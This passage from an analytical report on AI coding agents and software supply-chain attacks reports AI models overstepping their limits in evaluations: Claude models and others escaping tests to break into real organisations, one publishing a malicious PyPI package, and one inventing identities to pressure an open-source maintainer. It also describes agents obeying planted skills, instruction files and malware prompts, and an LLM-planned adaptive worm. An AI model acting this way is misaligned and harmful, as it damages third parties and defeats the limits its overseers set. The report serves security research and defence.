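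The Nx figures are for the models of summer 2025, and there seems to be no comparable count from a later attack. The blog openclawai-io.pages.dev describes a case from early 2026 in which a tampered editor extension for the security scanner Trivy instructed victims' agents to inspect the machine, write a report that included any credentials, and publish it from the victim's GitHub account. This was more than the Nx attacker had asked for, since an agent that complied would carry out the whole theft. The blog doesn't report how often agents complied.

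Laboratory results suggest that agents could be more compliant than they were in the Nx attack. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) tested whether AI coding editors would follow malicious instructions planted in material they read. Across five configurations, the agents complied with between 8 and 13 of 14 attempts to get them to search for unprotected credentials. The models were also from 2025, and the attack used prompt injection rather than malware that prompts the agent directly. The rates are probably higher than in the Nx attack because every test machine had a working agent and an agent could comply without finding anything worth stealing.

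Coding models have improved greatly since then, so a current agent that complied would probably search more thoroughly and understand more of what it found, but it might also be more likely to refuse. Without new measurements, it is hard to say which change matters more.

Attackers' choices are weak evidence that agents on victims' machines don't make thefts much more profitable. If they did, more attackers would presumably be asking the agents to search those machines. The Nx malware has been public since August 2025, and anyone could have copied its use of agents. Yet Miasma, one of the most prominent worms of 2026, still collects credentials with ordinary code and uses agents mainly to start itself.

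### The tampered Amazon Q extension

A month before the Nx attack, someone planted malicious instructions in Amazon Q's extension for the code editor VS Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a GitHub token in the build pipeline had excessive permissions. The attacker used it to add code to the extension's public repository, and the pipeline included that code in an official release. The instructions told the agent to delete the user's local files and cloud resources, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). AWS says a syntax error kept the malicious code from running, so it changed nothing in customers' systems.

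SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 installs of the extension since its launch. That is an upper limit on the number of users the attacker might have reached. Many would not have had the tampered version, which came out on 17 July and which AWS had replaced by the time of its 23 July bulletin.

If the code had run, the agent's abilities would have played some part, since the attacker was relying on the agent to find and delete things. But the agent was hardly necessary, because the attacker could already add code to the extension, and ordinary code can delete files. The official release was much more useful to the attacker than the agent's intelligence. The code failed before the agent received its instructions, so the incident doesn't show whether the agent would have followed them.

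### Miasma and agents' settings

The Miasma worm infected Red Hat's packages on 1 June 2026. Two days later, it infected another 57 npm packages and also began adding files to projects' source code on GitHub, so that the malware would start when a developer opened or tested the project, even if they hadn't installed a package.

SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) found five ways for the malware to start, three of which involved agents. In Claude Code and Gemini's command-line agent, the harness ran a command automatically when a session began, without any decision by the model. In Cursor, an AI code editor, the agent itself had to follow a planted instruction. The other two ways, through an automatic feature of VS Code and through the project's own tests, would have worked on a machine without an agent.

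Ordinary developer software commonly runs commands automatically. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* lists seven tools that Miasma exploited over the whole campaign, and four of them are conventional editors or package managers. The tools that run commands when a developer opens a folder or starts an agent session usually show a prompt first to confirm that the project is trusted, but SafeDep says developers accept it without reading.

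Miasma also used agents to stay on machines it had infected. Tenable, a security company, reports that both Miasma and Mini Shai-Hulud altered the settings of installed agents so that the malware ran at the start of each session. A developer who removed the infected package could therefore restart the malware by opening the agent.

In most of these cases, the agent was just another trusted program that ran commands automatically. Agents still increase n, the number of machines the attacker can reach, because some developers open a project with an agent but never open it in VS Code or run its tests. SafeDep doesn't report how many infections began in each tool, so the size of this effect is unknown.

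Stolen tokens and slow cleanup account for much of the Miasma worm's reach. The worm changed five of one maintainer's repositories within 49 seconds. According to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm*, it used a GitHub token created in January that still worked in June, even though the maintainer had replaced other tokens and rebuilt both laptops in May. SafeDep published a list of 123 infected repositories on 5 June. Six days later, 86 were still infected, and almost all of the clean ones belonged to owners with a security team.

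Some of the affected projects belonged to Microsoft. GitHub disabled 73 of the company's repositories, according to The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* reports that Microsoft later restored them and said it had notified "a small number of customers" who might have downloaded affected content.

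### The false Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, an attacker placed malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace where Cursor users download extensions, and they stayed available for about 11 hours. Cursor's *Security notice* says the extension tried to install a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to log in later. This failed on most machines because the malicious code had errors and one step needed administrator rights. The extension still sent the attacker details of the machine and left behind programs that kept running after the user removed the extension.

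At most 5,000 users received the malicious copies, and Anthropic's official version was unaffected. The attacker needed the agent only for its name, because people would install something that appeared to come from Anthropic. Any other popular extension would have worked as well.

Agents mattered more in how the attacker got that far. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran AI models for Cursor. Fireworks had exposed an access key, and the attacker used it to copy stored records of coding-agent sessions, which Cursor was allowed to use for training. A few of the records contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these to reach some of Cursor's business software, where they found more credentials, including one that let them change the marketplace.

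The record of a coding agent's session can include anything the agent read or the user typed, including passwords that nobody meant to save. In this case, a copy of the record was also on another company's system, where the developer could not see or delete it. By Cursor's count, fewer than 0.01% of its customers had credentials exposed in the records, but those credentials were enough to begin an attack that could have reached 5,000 machines.

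### Why access to AI services is worth stealing

Many AI services charge by use, so someone with a stolen credential can run models at the owner's expense. This gives the credential a resale value. A password for a company's internal system is useful mainly to someone who wants to attack that company, so a thief has to find such a buyer or carry out the attack personally. But almost anyone can use access to a good AI model, so the thief can sell it without knowing anything about the victim.

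Criminals also want other people's AI accounts because, if the AI company notices the misuse, it bans the victim's account and the criminal moves to another. Bissa Scanner's operator and the Tensorlake worm both targeted AI credentials.

These credentials are easy to find on developers' machines. GitGuardian found that OpenAI keys were among the four most common types of credential in the Nx leak. According to Wiz, most of the valid secrets in the files that agents helped find were for AI services or cloud platforms.

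Password-stealing malware has started to look for agents' data too. Gen Digital, which owns the Norton and Avast antivirus brands, reports that one such program targets the coding agents Cline and Continue, while another targets Claude, Cursor and OpenCode. An agent's files may hold login tokens, credentials for other services and a history of the developer's conversations. A thief could use the history to work out which credentials matter, saving some of the work of sorting them. Gen Digital counted detections, not successful infections, and says its findings don't reveal a new way of breaking into a machine.

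Stolen AI credentials can raise a campaign's income even if every agent refuses to help the malware. In the earlier hypothetical example of a poisoned package, each machine cost the attacker $5 and yielded $20 worth of passwords. If one machine in ten also holds an AI credential that sells for $50, the average income per machine rises from $20 to $25, and the extra $5 covers the cost of the whole campaign.

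The real increase could be much smaller. A credential is worth little if its account has a low spending limit or the owner cancels it quickly, and prices would fall if many thieves sold similar credentials. The reports on these incidents don't give prices, so the size of the increase is unknown.

### What would show a larger effect

The most useful evidence would come from comparing victims of the same attack. If machines with a working agent lost twice as many valid credentials as the others, agents might be helping attackers considerably. But people who use agents may also have more credentials to lose, so this comparison alone could mislead.

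Investigators could make a fairer comparison between victims whose agent refused and victims whose agent complied, if all of them had the same agent and received the same version of the malware. Wiz notes that a model's safeguards don't give the same result every time, so whether Claude refused a particular request in the Nx attack depended partly on chance. The two groups should therefore be similar in most other ways, and a large difference in what they lost would probably be due to the agent.

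Investigators could also record which credentials only the agent found and whether any led to another break-in. It would be a particularly worrying sign if agents acted differently on different machines, for example by ignoring most victims and immediately seeking the publishing rights of the few who maintain widely used packages.

To measure how much agents help attacks like Miasma, researchers would need to count the infected machines on which an agent was the only program that could have started the malware. To measure the value of stolen AI access, they would need sale prices and the share of machines that held a credential that still worked.

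## Whether agents install packages a person would refuse

Coding agents are good at noticing a misspelt package name but poor at questioning where a package comes from. The main evidence is a July 2026 study by Bagmar and Saraf, which tested long-known package tricks on agents but not on people. No published experiment seems to have tested the same tricks on both, so the human side of the comparison has to come from older counts and studies of slightly different mistakes. Attackers have started to target agents with packages, skills and instruction files, although the reports show many more downloads than confirmed victims.

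### Old tricks tried on agents

Bagmar and Saraf built small, ordinary-looking Python projects, each with one trick hidden in it, usually in the setup instructions. They then asked an agent to set up the project, without mentioning security. The twelve scenarios fell into five classes: false names, untrusted sources, versions with known flaws, altered settings and misleading error messages. They tested nine pairings of model and harness. Claude Code ran three Claude models, GitHub's Copilot CLI ran two of those models, OpenAI's Codex CLI ran three GPT models, and Cursor selected a model automatically.

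Each pairing had 10 runs in most scenarios and 30 in five others, where ten different packages were tried three times each. An agent counted as catching a trick only if it avoided the bad package or warned about it before installing. A later warning counted as a failure, because a package can run code during installation. The researchers scored the runs mainly by what the agent had installed or tried to install, so an agent got no credit for saying it was careful.

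The table adds up the runs of all nine pairings. It has 13 rows because one scenario had two versions.

| What was wrong | Runs in which agents caught it | Pairings that caught it in most runs |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling | 268 of 270 | 9 |
| Swapped letters in the project's list of dependencies | 270 of 270 | 9 |
| Plausible variant of a name, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 | 8 |
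| Misspelling with a reassuring explanation | 234 of 270 | 8 |
| Two files that disagree about the name | 90 of 90 | 9 |
| 377 misspelt names at once | 44 of 90 | 4 |
| Private source that also supplies a fake copy of a public package | 55 of 90 | 5 |
| Untrusted source on the same machine | 17 of 90 | 1 |
| Untrusted source on the internet | 30 of 90 | 3 |
| Untrusted source mentioned only in the dependency list | 25 of 90 | 2 |
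| Version with a known flaw | 0 of 270 | 0 |
| Altered settings that add an untrusted source | 30 of 90 | 3 |
| Error message that recommends a package | 90 of 90 | 9 |

Plain misspellings rarely worked. Plausible variants worked more often, but Cursor accounted for 28 of the 53 cases in which they did. Across the first four rows, agents tried to install a package under a false name 91 times. They corrected or flagged the name in 68 of those cases, but only after the attempt, when the damage could already have been done.

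Agents caught the four source tricks less often, in 127 of 360 runs (35%), and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code accounted for 40 of those catches. The researchers suspect that the models' training data contains many security warnings about misspelt names but mostly shows extra package sources in legitimate use. Companies often keep internal packages on their own source, and the address of one legitimate extra source, for the machine-learning library PyTorch, appears in more than 10,000 public dependency lists. An agent that refused every unfamiliar source would therefore also refuse to set up many harmless projects.

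No agent declined a package version with a known flaw, even though the models could describe the same flaws when asked. This matters less for the attacks discussed here, because a flawed version isn't malware and an attacker still has to find a way to exploit it.

The researchers repeated some of the tests on npm and on Cargo, Rust's package system. Opus caught a misspelt npm package name, while Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 installed the package without comment. Opus also refused to install from an untrusted npm source on the internet, but it installed from one on the same machine and warned about it afterwards.

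Most of the tricks had only one example each, so other examples could give different rates. The study also measures only what happens once an agent is working on a poisoned project. It therefore provides evidence about p, the chance of success in the cost formula, but little evidence about n, the number of machines the attacker can reach. The attacker still has to persuade developers to set up a poisoned project, or slip a change into the documents of a popular one.

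### The same model in a different harness

In the study's most surprising result, Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted source in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. The model, project and machine were the same, and only the harness differed. If the harness made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about once in 9,000 tries.

When the untrusted source was on the internet, Sonnet 4.6 missed it in all 10 runs in Claude Code and caught it in all 10 in Copilot CLI, so Claude Code was not safer in general.

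Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause before it runs a command, which they think gives the model a chance to stop if it has detected a problem. They attribute the second to Copilot's built-in security instructions. Both explanations are plausible, but the test changed the whole harness at once, so it can't show which part made the difference. Every run was automatic, with nobody there to approve or refuse anything, so the difference didn't come from human judgement.

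### Security prompts and a fixed check

Telling agents to be careful helped when the warning was about the right danger. The three GPT models caught an untrusted source in the dependency list in none of 15 runs without a security prompt, 5 of 15 with a general reminder, and 14 of 15 with the most specific instructions. The gain from the general reminder is doubtful, because the same models caught the same trick in 9 of 30 runs without a security prompt in the main experiment. The further gain from the most specific instructions is too large for such variation between experiments to explain.

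The same prompts had no effect on versions with known flaws. With a prompt about versions instead, Sonnet caught the problem in all 10 runs, up from 2. A security prompt can help a lot, but the developer has to know which danger to mention, and a developer who knows that would probably have checked anyway.

In another test, Sonnet installed a malicious package from an untrusted source in all 10 runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review, Sonnet identified the package every time, but the package was already installed.

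Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a working version of the pre-installation check they recommend, in about 400 lines of code. It caught 10 of the 11 scenarios they tested, missing only the misleading error message, which every agent had caught unaided. It wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most popular PyPI packages.

The program was designed to catch these tricks, so its score of 10 out of 11 shows that it works as intended, but not how well it would do against an attacker who had studied it. The program also covers only one way of installing Python packages. Still, it takes few resources to run and doesn't depend on which model the developer uses.

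A fixed check can also enforce the wrong rule. *YUL* (2026) describes a tool that stops agents from choosing outdated versions. In runs where staleness was a problem, agents ended on the latest release in 39 of 42 with Opus and 52 of 54 with a DeepSeek model. The latest release avoids many known flaws, but when a worm like Shai-Hulud takes over a trusted package, that release is the malicious one, and a developer with an old version is safe.

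### How people do on the same tricks

People were installing the wrong packages long before they had coding agents. Bagmar and Saraf cite a 2016 thesis by Nikolai Tschacher that recorded 45,334 installations of typosquats across the Python, npm and RubyGems registries in two weeks.

This number can't be compared directly with the agents' results because it is a count, not a rate. We don't know how many correct installations took place in the same two weeks, so we can't say whether people went wrong once in a thousand times or once in a million. The mistakes also differ, since a typosquat traditionally relies on people mistyping a name, whereas the agents in the experiment were reading a false name that somebody else had written. Agents presumably mistype very little, so handing the job to one may well make a developer safer against the oldest form of this attack.

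There is even less evidence about untrusted sources. Bagmar and Saraf acknowledge that people probably miss these too, and say their argument about the lost pause describes a mechanism, not a measured difference. The closest measurement of that pause's value is Anthropic's approval experiment, in which testers caught the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The agents caught the source tricks in 35% of runs. The tasks were too different to show that agents are better, but the figures give little reason to assume that an ordinary developer would have noticed what the agents missed. If developers would have missed the same source tricks more than 65% of the time, agents are lowering the attacker's chance of success.

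The closest available comparison between agents and people concerns flawed packages, not malicious ones. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in popular GitHub projects. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a publicly known flaw 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. In both cases, a safer version was usually available. Across all their changes, people fixed 1,316 more flawed dependencies than they introduced, while agents introduced 98 more than they fixed.

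Agents did worse in this comparison, but Singla and colleagues warn that they don't know whether agents and people were doing the same kind of work. They probably weren't, because people's proposals averaged almost ten dependency changes each and agents' fewer than two. Some of the human proposals may therefore have been deliberate clean-ups. The gap also disappears for the most serious flaws. Agents introduced 290 critical flaws in 37,574 additions and updates, and people introduced 305 in 40,110, or about 0.8 per hundred for both.

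People mostly choose a flawed version of a package because they didn't look it up, whereas they usually install malware because someone deceived them. Someone who is careless about versions may still be suspicious enough to avoid malware. The study therefore offers some evidence that agents take less care over packages than people do, but little evidence that attackers can fool agents more easily.

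### Names that models invent

Agents could also introduce a risk that people don't, because language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register the invented name and wait for an agent to install the package. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the word "slopsquatting" for this attack.

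*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) provides the best recent measurement. It put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned. That is no better than the best commercial models of 2024, which Spracklen and colleagues tested with the same questions. The open models in that earlier study invented 21.7% on average, but the one open model in the new test did about as well as the commercial ones.

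An invented package name is harmless until somebody registers it, because the installation fails. Churilov checked the registries about six months after the test and found that 25 of 2,282 invented names had been registered. One had carried malware, which npm had removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others.

For a rough estimate of the danger, suppose 4% of the package names a model mentions are invented and all invented names are equally common. If only one of the 2,282 is malicious, a developer who installs everything the model mentions will install it about once in 57,000 packages. If the 22 uninspected packages are malicious too, the developer will install a malicious package about once in 2,500. In practice, some invented names are more common than others, so a package registered under a common one would be installed more often than this estimate suggests.

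At least 23 other names that the models suggested had carried malware before the registries removed it. Attackers may have picked these names for reasons unrelated to AI. Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 54 are one character away from a real package, so they could also serve as ordinary typosquats. There is no confirmed case in which an attacker chose a name because models invent it and a developer's agent then installed the package.

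Churilov tested models answering questions, not agents that can look up package names. An agent that tries to install a package that doesn't exist gets an error and can correct itself. In a control experiment by Bagmar and Saraf, all seven models worked out the right name for a required package in every run, even though the project's documents did not give it. But a lookup shows only that a package exists, so this protection fails once an attacker has registered the name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small models running on a user's own computer already existed on PyPI as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes. Churilov's method excludes names that already existed, so it would miss an agent that confidently picked the wrong real package.

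Invented package names can also spread through text that agents read. One such name spread through skills into 237 code repositories before a researcher became the first to register it, according to longform.social.

Another group of researchers tested a related weakness on real companies. Some websites publish a version of their documentation for AI systems, and TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that on 120 domains this documentation referred to names that nobody owned. Agents installed the researchers' code inside corporate networks, including those of Fortune 500 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test because the agents were doing real work. A person following the same instructions would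 also have installed the code, but few people read documentation written for AI systems.

### PromptMink and the planted instruction file

Attackers have tried to exploit this trust. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes PromptMink, a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs attributes to the North Korean group Famous Chollima. Over seven months, the attackers published more than 300 versions of 60 packages, mostly for cryptocurrency developers. Some packages were bait that contained no malicious code but depended on other packages that did. The bait packages had unusually boastful documentation, which Pezo thinks was written for agents looking for a package to suit their task.

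Pezo says the bait packages tricked agents more successfully than they tricked people. The claim rests on two cases. In January 2026, a bot on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, wrote that it had used one of the packages to create a cryptocurrency. In February, a hackathon project added the same package in a change that named Claude Opus as co-author.

Neither case is conclusive. The attackers may have controlled the Moltbook bot, according to longform.social. Claude helped write the hackathon change, but we can't tell from it whether Claude or the developer chose the package. A careful person might well have accepted the package too, because it was bait that in turn used the malicious package (The Hacker News, 2026). We also can't conclude from two cases that agents are easier to fool than people without knowing how many people the same packages fooled.

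A more recent incident comes closest to something only an agent would fall for. On 22 October 2026, the company Forever Security reported finding an instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, says the file directed any coding agent that read it to install a known malicious npm package. Forever Security stopped the agent before any code ran, but could not find out how the file got there.

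A person would probably never have opened the file, let alone obeyed it. Coding agents look for such files in the folder where they start and treat them as instructions for the job. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that Codex followed a similar file in more than 90% of attempts in Forever Security's tests, and that about half of the company's customers had started an agent in the Downloads folder. Forever Security sells the kind of monitoring that stopped the attack, and its customers may not be typical. The case has one known target and no known victim, so it shows that somebody is trying this method but not that attackers gain from it.

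### Malicious skills

Skills have attracted far more attackers, and any code in a skill runs with the user's permissions.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026 for *Do Not Mention This to the User*. They ran the suspicious ones in isolation to see what they did, and confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630 of all the skills collected. A single attacker had made 54% of the malicious skills. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

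Later studies found higher shares. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 83 malicious skills in a random sample of 17,022, about one in 200, and another 437 that exposed credentials through the developer's carelessness. The security company ESET puts the share of malicious skills at about one in 300, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns*.

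Paubox, apparently reporting on the same research, says the number of malicious skills grew fivefold between March and May 2026, from around 600 to more than 3,000. But the number of skills scanned rose from 60,000 to almost 900,000 over the same period, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to about 0.3%.

Few users choose skills at random, and a malicious skill can become popular. In August 2026, Zenity (2026), a company that sells security for AI agents, reported a malicious skill that had gone unnoticed for months. It had more than 250,000 installs and had become one of the 150 most popular skills on the registry that hosted it. The largest family of malicious skills had 1.7 million installs. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that these figures count total installs, not separate users, and that Zenity could not say how many people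 the attack had harmed.

The number of victims could be far smaller than the 1.7 million installs. The attackers first published harmless copies of real skills and added the malicious part only after downloads had built up, so some people may have installed and abandoned a copy while it was still harmless. Suppose each user accounts for five installs, half of the users no longer had the skill when it became malicious, and the agent carried out the theft for three-quarters of the rest. There would then be about 127,000 victims. All three assumptions are invented, and different ones could easily give a tenth of that number.

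The last assumption has some experimental support. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, hid harmful commands in 2,826 skills that looked useful. Google's Gemini CLI tried to run the hidden command in about 96% of runs, and Alibaba's Qwen Code in 72% to 74%. The agents explicitly recognised the danger in only 2% of runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the command or not reached it.

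Those results show much about what happens after someone installs a malicious skill, but less about whether an agent installs things a person would refuse, because a person usually picks the skill. Here, agents have introduced a new kind of download that people trust too readily, which raises n in the cost formula.

### One trick on many machines

Even if agents install malicious packages no more often than people do on average, they might tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Developers' habits vary widely, but the agents they use may run on only a handful of models. An attacker who finds a way to get one model to install a malicious package could then use it against most of that model's users.

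In 56 of the 72 sets of 10 runs that Bagmar and Saraf report, a given pairing of model and harness either caught the trick every time or missed it every time. People, by contrast, vary from one to the next and from day to day. Because attackers have access to the same models as everyone else, they can test a lure on those models before using it. Pezo considers this the main difference between tricking agents and tricking people.

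Invented names show a similar pattern, with more variation. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) asked six models who owned various GitHub repositories. They were wrong in 92.4% of runs for repositories published in 2025 but in only 0.9% for old ones. For some recent repositories, a model gave the same wrong answer more than 90% of the time, which would send most of its users to the same wrong repository. Other models spread their mistakes over many names. Churilov found 104 package names that all five models invented, but these were less than 5% of all the invented names, so an attacker who registered a typical one would reach the users of only some models.

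Differences between harnesses weaken the argument further, but more for some tricks than for others. If the nine pairings in Bagmar and Saraf's study had equal numbers of users, the untrusted source on the internet would have fooled the agents of two-thirds of them. A plausible misspelling would have fooled the agents of about a fifth, mostly Cursor users. But eight of the nine pairings usually missed the untrusted source on the same machine, so the choice of harness protected hardly anyone from it. An attacker needs only one trick that works on most pairings.

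Attackers are also at a disadvantage when many developers use the same model. The company that makes it can correct a bad habit for all of them at once, whereas developers who had the habit themselves would each have to unlearn it. AI companies often update their models and harnesses without announcing it, so a trick that worked in a test last week may fail on every machine today.

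## Whether an agent can repeat a known attack on its own

AI agents can now carry out a known kind of attack from start to finish without human help, and the best can adapt it to a target they haven't seen before. There seems to be no published test in which an agent kept an attack going while a security team tried to stop it.

An agent that can only repeat a known package attack adds little for an attacker, because the Shai-Hulud code is free and already copies itself without an agent. An agent that can adapt an attack to a new target is worth much more, because this used to take an expert's time for each target. An agent's ability to keep an attack going while defenders respond determines how many machines the attack reaches.

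Apart from the automated attacks on websites that Google reported in November, most of the evidence comes from tests. Some of those tests reached real companies by accident.

### A worm that plans its own attacks

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws it exploits stops it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to plan a separate attack on each machine it reaches. Anyone can download the model, which dates from 2025 and runs on a single high-end graphics processor. In each of 15 trials, the researchers released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and left it alone for seven days.

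On average, the worm correctly identified a flaw on 31.3 machines, gained administrator access to 23.1 and started a copy of itself on 20.4. In some runs its copies made further copies, reaching seven generations. The paper gives 23.1 machines as 73.8% of the network, but it is 70% of the network's 33 machines. Dividing 23.1 by 31.3 gives 73.8%, so that figure is almost certainly the share of machines whose flaw the worm had already identified. The worm sometimes rewrote its own code, which made its logs unreliable, so the researchers also checked directly which machines it had taken over.

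The worm identified the right flaw in 82% of attempts, but only 44% of its attempts to exploit a flaw succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, it chose a suitable method but wrote faulty code. Once it had control of a machine, it copied itself 88% of the time.

The worm kept spreading despite these failures because each copy worked on its own, so when one failed to take over a machine, another could try a different approach. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, three attempts would take over a machine 82% of the time, and five would 94% of the time. After a week, the worm had taken over only 70% of the machines, so the attempts were not independent. Some machines withstood repeated attempts, and the worm's growth slowed as only these were left.

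This experiment is good evidence that an agent can adapt. The machines ran different versions of Linux and Windows and had different flaws, and the worm started with no information about those flaws. The researchers also tested it on three machines with flaws published after the model's training ended. It gained full control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts, using public information it looked up during the attack. For two of the three, that information included instructions for exploiting the flaw, so the worm was adapting a known method rather than inventing one.

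But people did much of the preparation. Guan and colleagues built an elaborate harness that kept a fairly weak model on track, and gave it ready-made tools for copying itself, which it couldn't do reliably without them. That work is part of F, the fixed cost in the cost formula. An attacker would have to repeat most of it, because the researchers withheld the code, the tools and much of the harness's design. They also left out any features for hiding the worm, and are setting up a process for vetted researchers to request access. These choices make the paper less useful to criminals, but also make the result harder for other researchers to reproduce.

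The paper says each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the worm runs its model on processors it has captured. In the main experiment, though, the model ran on a shared pool of the researchers' own processors. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a captured machine in about 22 of 32 attempts. The claim of zero cost therefore combines results from two experiments. It also matters less for package attacks, where v, the cost of each additional target, was already close to zero.

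The test network was far easier to attack than most real ones. The researchers had planted at least one flaw in every machine, every machine could reach every other, and none ran antivirus or other defensive software. Guan and colleagues chose these conditions to test whether the agent could work out an attack, and they say the results do not show whether it could find rare targets or avoid detection. If only one machine in ten had a flaw, and the worm spent as long on machines without flaws as on those with them, it would take about 50 days instead of five to reach half of the flawed machines.

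Developers' machines differ in other ways too. Most laptops accept few connections from other computers and don't have a processor that could run the worm's model. A package attack doesn't need those connections, but it does require publishing rights. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent could get those rights, because its worm spread directly across a network.

The worm was also slow. It took about five days to reach half of a small network, far longer than the script in the AntV attack took to infect hundreds of packages. Guan and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as models become cheaper and faster to run. For now, an attacker who already has publishing rights would do better to spread the attack with a script.

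### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models might have reached the internet. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing an exercise in which an agent breaks into a mock network to retrieve a hidden piece of data. They were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, and then searched about 481 million records without finding another as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, in each of which a single agent worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours.

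One of them was a small but complete supply-chain attack. Claude Mythos 5 found a fictional company's instructions telling new developers to install a package that did not exist on PyPI. It published a malicious package under that name, and 15 real systems installed it. One of these systems was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The model used credentials taken from that scanner to get into the company's database. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour.

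This is strong evidence of ability because the registry and the victims were real, and nobody had told the model to attack a registry or shown it how. The model noticed a missing package name, wrote malware, published it under that name and used what it stole. This trick is well known, so the case mainly shows an agent repeating a known attack. It also shows some adaptation, since the model didn't know the security company existed until the company's scanner installed the package.

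The attack had limited reach because the package's name came from a fictional document, so no real developer had a reason to install it. Most of the 15 systems were probably automated scanners. Like the first imitator of Shai-Hulud, the model could publish malware but did not control a widely used package.

The other incidents involved no packages. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real. Anthropic says the models in the three incidents it first reported used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Because the organisations in these cases were poorly protected, the incidents don't show how well an agent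 would do against well-protected ones.

Dividing seven runs by 141,006 doesn't give a success rate, because in most of the other runs the model presumably completed the exercise or gave up without attacking anyone outside it. Measuring ability would require many runs of the same task, but Anthropic was searching old records for accidents.

The incidents do not show that criminals are misusing agents either. The evaluators set the task, nobody chose the victims for profit, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public versions. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents, so a criminal would have to defeat such safeguards or use a model that lacks them. Evidence of criminal use has to come from real attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that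 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which exploited a new kind of weakness.

Anthropic has changed its explanation of why the models attacked real systems. In July it thought the models had believed everything was simulated, and it mostly blamed the faulty test set-up. By September it had concluded that they had dismissed good evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In a recreation of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. These rates measure how readily a model oversteps, not how well it attacks. A criminal who orders an attack needs a capable model that complies, but doesn't need it to misjudge whether its targets are real.

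Other companies' models have done similar things. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape a test environment and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In most cases across the four companies, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

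### An attempt to win over a maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident, which is more directly relevant to package attacks. It deliberately gave agents internet access for a cybersecurity exercise, which it ran 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions in 10 of those runs that went beyond the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

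In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried, without human help, to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Winning over a maintainer seems to have been the stage that limited the North Korean group behind the axios compromise.

AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. The incident also shows that agents can build on each other's work, since later agents found and used accounts and other material that one agent had left behind.

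Faulty instructions partly explain why agents went beyond the intended limits. In some runs, the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed otherwise. OpenAI notes that they named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. But some agents exceeded the limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

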